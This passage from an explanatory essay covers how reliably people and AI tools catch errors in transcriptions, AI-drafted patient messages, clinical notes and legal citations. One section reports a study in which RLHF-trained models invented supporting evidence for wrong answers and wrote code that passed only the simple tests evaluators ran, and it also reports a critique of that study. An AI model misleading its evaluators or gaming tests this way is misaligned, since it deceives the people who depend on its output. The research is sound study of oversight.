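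The machine changed digits without using OCR. To save space, it divided the image into small patches, stored one copy of patches that looked alike, and reused that copy wherever they occurred. When it wrongly matched two different digits, it printed the wrong one, sharp and neatly aligned. Xerox at first pointed to a low-quality setting that carried a warning about character substitution, but Kriesel showed that the fault also occurred at higher settings, and the company issued a fix. By then the fault had existed for about eight years.

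Anyone checking a transcription against such a scan would find that they matched. Two systems reading the scan would also agree with each other, and a strip of the image would show a clear 14.13. Only the paper original or a conflict with other information, such as the size of the room on the plan, could reveal the error.

### Planting known errors

Errors planted in a transcription can show how many real ones a checker misses. The project inserts them, keeps a list, and sees how many the checker finds. If the checker finds planted and real errors equally often, then

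estimated real errors = real errors found × planted errors ÷ planted errors found

Suppose the project plants 50 errors and the checker finds 35 of them, along with 28 real ones. The estimated total of real errors is 28 × 50 ÷ 35 = 40, so about 12 remain. With only 50 planted errors, the estimate could be off by chance alone, and the true total could be from about 34 to 49.

The estimate of remaining errors will be too low if the planted errors are too easy. If they were all strings like "cbairs", the checker might find 45 of the 50. The formula would then give a total of 31, which implies that only three real errors remained, when there were still 12. Altered numbers and negated statements, as in *QE4PE*, are harder to spot. The project can also slip in the model's uncorrected transcriptions of pages that people have already double-keyed. The errors are then the kind the model makes, and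 the project already has the right answers.

Planted errors may also keep people alert, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely find. Airport security similarly projects images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener that the threat was fictional. If 0.8% of a transcription's lines contain a wrong word that fits the context, planting one in every 50 lines raises the share to about 2.8%. Judging by the laboratory searches, planting errors in bursts and promptly telling checkers what they missed may work better than planting a few far apart. This may also raise false alarms, but when checkers compare the text with the scan, a false alarm only means looking at the scan again.

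The project must remove the planted errors afterwards, including those that nobody found. This is easy with double-keyed pages, because the correct text already exists and the project can throw the test copy away.

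## How far do these findings carry over to checking other AI output?

Researchers can also plant errors to test how well people check text that a language model has composed instead of copied. Joshua Biro and his colleagues did this with replies to patients in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Primary care physicians get almost 50 electronic messages a day from patients, according to Biro and Ratwani in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, and many hospitals now have a language model draft answers for a doctor to edit and send.

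PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports on 20 physicians at 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. They reviewed 18 patients' messages, each with a draft reply, and "sent" the replies after making any changes they wanted. Four of the drafts contained errors. The right-hand column below is an inference from those errors and not part of the study.

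| Error in the draft | What a physician needed to do to catch it |
| --- | --- |
| A typo in the name of a medication | Read the letters of the name |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Know the current advice |
| No urgency about a possible blood clot | Judge the symptoms in the patient's message |
| A stomach bug suggested for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes | Think of a diagnosis that the draft didn't mention |

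On average, the 20 physicians missed two thirds of the errors in the AI-drafted patient portal messages. At least 13 missed each error, and only one caught all four. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without edits, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. So for every error, at least four physicians edited the draft but left the mistake in. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

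### Wrong words and wrong claims

The typo in the drug name is the error that most resembles a transcription error. Laboratory proofreaders caught 89% of nonwords, and students reading for comprehension circled 71% of misspellings, but at most seven of these 20 physicians (35%) corrected the typo. If the misspelled name could pass for a drug, it would have been easy to miss, like a wrong word that fits its context. But the physicians may also have paid little attention to spelling because they were answering patients, not proofreading.

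Reading more carefully wouldn't have helped a physician who didn't know that the vaccination advice had changed. The patient's message doesn't contain the current advice, so the physician would have had to look it up. Similarly, some of the students who corrected a translation about Steve Jobs probably didn't know the English idiom that the software had got wrong.

The child with ketoacidosis is a different case, because presumably all 20 physicians knew the condition, yet only five noticed that the draft had missed it. As in the Moses illusion, having the knowledge wasn't enough. Biro and Ratwani suggest several explanations, including automation bias and the difficulty of thinking of another diagnosis when one is already on the screen. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because all the physicians worked from AI drafts. Some might also have missed the ketoacidosis in a colleague's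 draft, or when writing the reply themselves.

The rarity of errors probably explains little here. The researchers suggest that physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, but four in 18 is a high error rate. In a picture search where one display in ten contained a target, people missed 19% of the targets.

Doctors seem to use drafts more selectively in real work than in the simulation. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, describe two live pilots in which staff used 12% and 20% of the drafts. In a third pilot, staff sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts. A faulty draft therefore has fewer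 chances to reach a patient than the simulation suggests. But staff also complained about the drafts' tone and relevance, so the low figures don't show that staff catch medical errors in the drafts they keep.

### Notes and summaries

AI scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Biro and Ratwani describe a test in which two scribes produced 44 notes from scripted conversations. The notes contained 127 errors, mostly omissions, and physicians took almost four and a half minutes to correct each one.

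Checking a note or a summary is harder than checking a transcription because a good summary leaves things out. A program can find every difference between a transcription and its page, but counting the omissions in a note requires first deciding which facts belong in it. That decision can greatly change the result. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes by three commercial scribes and found a verified failure in 31.3% of them. In a sample of the notes, the figure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard the auditors applied.

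Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, measured how many omissions clinicians find when they have the source. Three clinicians did 75 reviews of AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays, marking important content that the summary lacked. In about half of the reviews, software had already flagged source passages that it classed as important and missing from the summary.

| | Without flags | With flags |
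| --- | --- | --- |
| Omissions the clinicians marked | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions the clinicians marked or the software flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

Without flags, clinicians who had the source and were looking for omissions found half of them in eleven minutes. Another language model had labelled the omissions, so some of the misses are probably differences of opinion about what counts as one. Two clinicians who labelled a sample of the documents did not fully agree with each other.

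The 79% includes every omission that the software flagged, even those where the clinician ignored the flag. The software flagged 56.7% of the omissions, and the clinicians found another 22.3% on their own. The clinicians must have marked about two thirds of the omissions that the software flagged (38 of the 56.7 percentage points).

Of the 43.3% that the software didn't flag, the clinicians found 22.3 points, or about 51%. That is almost the same as their rate without flags, so they don't seem to have neglected unflagged passages, which is a risk with any highlighting. Still, the flags did not clearly improve the summaries. The clinicians corrected unsupported sentences about equally often whether or not the software had flagged them, and an automated count found similar reductions in omissions in both groups after editing. With only three clinicians, the study could easily have missed a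 moderate effect.

### What carries over from transcription

Some AI notes contain errors like "6 May", which a reader can't detect from the text alone. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report that two of the three scribes in the audit wrote up a physical examination for telephone consultations. Such a sentence would look normal in almost any note. *GauntletScore* (2026), which describes an automated fact-checker, gives the example of an AI-drafted message that credited a lawyer with an appeal case he had only written about. To catch either error, a reader needs the recording, the court record or their own memory of what happened.

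People probably also read expected content less closely, whether it is a word or a whole statement. A doctor who has read thousands of notes recording a routine examination may hardly notice another one. The reading experiments support this only by analogy, since they measured how long people spent on single words.

The methods of comparison carry over less well. To check a claim in a summary, the reviewer may have to find three relevant passages in a hundred pages, understand them, and decide whether the claim follows. Double keying doesn't transfer directly either. Two doctors who answer the same message will write different replies, so a program comparing them would list nearly every word as a disagreement. Double keying could work for the parts that have one right answer, such as a drug, a dose or a date.

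### Does fluency itself mislead?

People may miss errors in fluent text because it contains fewer signs of error. A stronger claim is that fluency makes people believe what they read. Psychologists have some evidence for this. In 1977 Lynn Hasher and others found that students rated plausible statements as more likely to be true if they had seen them before. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about half the time and the easy-to-read ones more often. The usual explanation is that people treat processing fluency, the ease with which they take something in, as a sign that it is true.

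A person who can't check a statement may well rely on its fluency. Fluency should matter less to a reviewer with the source open, and it can't explain why reviewers confuse right and wrong sentences in the same text. If all the sentences read equally well, fluency should make people readier to accept both the true and the false ones. In signal detection terms, that raises the threshold for flagging an error and leaves d′ unchanged. Losing garbled words as a cue lowers d′, because the reviewer has less evidence of errors. The translation studies offer little support for the stronger claim, since Google's editors changed GPT-4's fluent paragraphs more often than those by human translators.

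*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a better-known experiment, which tested outputs that had become more convincing without becoming more accurate. It compared people's judgments of a model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers often use this training, which rewards a model for outputs that people approve of, or that a second model predicts they would approve of. If people approve of some wrong answers, the training can reward those too.

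In one task, 35 evaluators saw a model's choice between two answers to a question about a long passage, along with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. The models were hardly more accurate after training, but people approved their outputs more often. People accepted wrong answers to the questions 41.0% of the time before the models' training and 65.1% of the time afterwards. When the training used a more general reward, the rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Acceptance of faulty programs rose by 18.3 percentage points.

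Ease of reading can't explain the result with programs, because the trained model's code was less readable. The students had used an average of 2.4 simple tests to check each program. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, and it learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. When answering questions, the trained models selected or invented supporting evidence and argued consistently for the wrong answer. The evaluators had the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. At 300 words a minute, they could have read only a quarter of it in the time allowed.

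Later work has weakened the claim about training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially likely to reward bad outputs. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. The measurements of the evaluators may still be informative, since people accepted more of these particular wrong answers, but they don't show what ordinary training does.

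Explanations can also lead people to rely on a persuasive text instead of the source. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes a study in which people checked AI-generated answers against a PDF. Some had only the PDF, some also had passages retrieved from it by a search program, and some had explanations written by a language model. Both kinds of help made people faster, but the explanations also made them rely more on the answers and detect fewer of the wrong ones. For complex questions, the researchers think people may be more accurate if they are sent to the whole document.

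### Experts, tools and AI reviewers

Experts who set out to find errors often catch a much larger share than the physicians did in their drafts. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment by Roman Gertz and others in which senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors planted in 200 radiology reports, and less senior colleagues caught 80.0%. The errors included omissions, misspellings and confusions of left and right. The radiologists were reading a familiar kind of report and did not have to reply to patients, which may explain much of the difference. Professional transcriptionists, who could replay the recording, removed about 94% of the errors in dictated notes.

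GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the errors in the same reports and took 3.5 seconds a report, while the fastest person took 25.1 seconds. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, a test on Chinese reports, DeepSeek-R1 found 84.4% of the errors when its instructions included examples. Two residents found 51.6% and 53.1%, and more senior radiologists found between 68.8% and 93.8%. Results vary with the test, though. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) found that both models failed when their instructions included no examples.

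A high detection rate can also come with many false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in the citations of legal briefs. GPT-5, working through each excerpt in several steps, found 84.4% of them but had an F1 score of only 55.0%. The share of its flags that were right (P) follows from F1 and the share of errors found (R):

P = F1 × R ÷ (2R − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 ÷ (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

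If F1 was calculated from the pooled counts, about six in ten flags were false. That may be acceptable if a lawyer can dismiss a flag by opening the cited case, but after a morning of false alarms some lawyers will stop opening the cases.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had language models and two commercial reviewing tools review them. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together the systems found 93 because they missed different ones. Litvak cites a similar experiment across eight fields in which the best arrangement found 71.6% of the errors.

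The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration (publishing the plan of a study in advance) and about reporting all the measures, and no system flagged their absence. At least one system caught each of the other 93 errors, but someone would have to read every system's comments to benefit from all of them. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and the eleven systems in Litvak's results made 3,641 in total, or about 364 a paper. Many must be duplicates and some may point out real faults in the original papers, but Litvak did not measure how many were wrong.

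Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in models that check clinical notes against the transcript of the consultation. Fox works at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error and measured how often a model scored the faulty note lower. Guessing would give 0.50. Across eight designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact, which leaves no text for the model to check. Changing the wording of the instructions or taking votes didn't help much.

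The remedy that did help was having the software list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the sound ones. Another, which did everything in a single step, detected 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms. Both have a d′ of about 1.2, so the second version detected more mostly because it has a lower threshold for flagging a note.

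The gap between catching omissions and catching factual errors may be smaller for people than for software. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians in Biro's study caught both at roughly the same rate, though both rates were low and the study included only four errors. If the difference between people and software holds up, reviewers could leave most altered facts to software and spend their time looking for omissions.

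### What a requirement of human review should specify

Courts and hospitals often respond to AI errors by requiring that a person review the output. In September 2026, according to *GauntletScore*, the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit proposed that a person verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI. This is more useful than a general duty to review because it specifies what a lawyer must verify. A physician could arguably meet a general duty by reading a draft and pressing "send", but in Biro's study this kind of review missed two-thirds of the errors.

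A requirement to check AI output should first name the source to check it against, such as the court's decision for a legal citation, the recording or transcript for a clinical note, or the current guideline for vaccination advice. The reviewer also needs access to that source. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out that people without subscriptions to commercial legal databases are at a disadvantage in checking citations. Unless the rule accounts for this, people will sign off on citations they couldn't have checked.

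It should also describe the method, because telling people to "read carefully" doesn't lead them to notice a missing diagnosis. A physician could note the likely diagnoses from the patient's message before opening the draft, just as a transcription checker can read the scan before the transcription. Someone checking a summary could list the important facts in the source and make sure the summary includes each one. None of these studies tested either procedure on people, so the case for them rests on the priming experiments and on what helped the models.

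People can follow the method only if they have enough time. If checking a draft reply properly takes two minutes, checking 50 takes an hour and 40 minutes, which a clinic has to put in the schedule. The live pilots give little reason to expect that the drafts will save that much time. In one pilot in Hu and colleagues' review, doctors with access to drafts spent significantly longer reading and no less time replying.

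Finally, the organisation should measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some in ordinary work, as a transcription project can. If a group catches 24 of 30 planted errors, its measured detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 92%. Estimating it to within five percentage points takes about 250 planted errors, spread over many reviewers and weeks. The organisation should also count the sound passages that reviewers flag.

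Studies should report how often reviewers catch each kind of error. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of 70 altered facts and 30% of 30 omissions. Their overall rate is 72%, and a reader who saw only that figure couldn't tell that they miss most omissions. A hospital that knew this could have a second reviewer check for omissions with a checklist, or stop using the tool for messages where a missing warning could be fatal.
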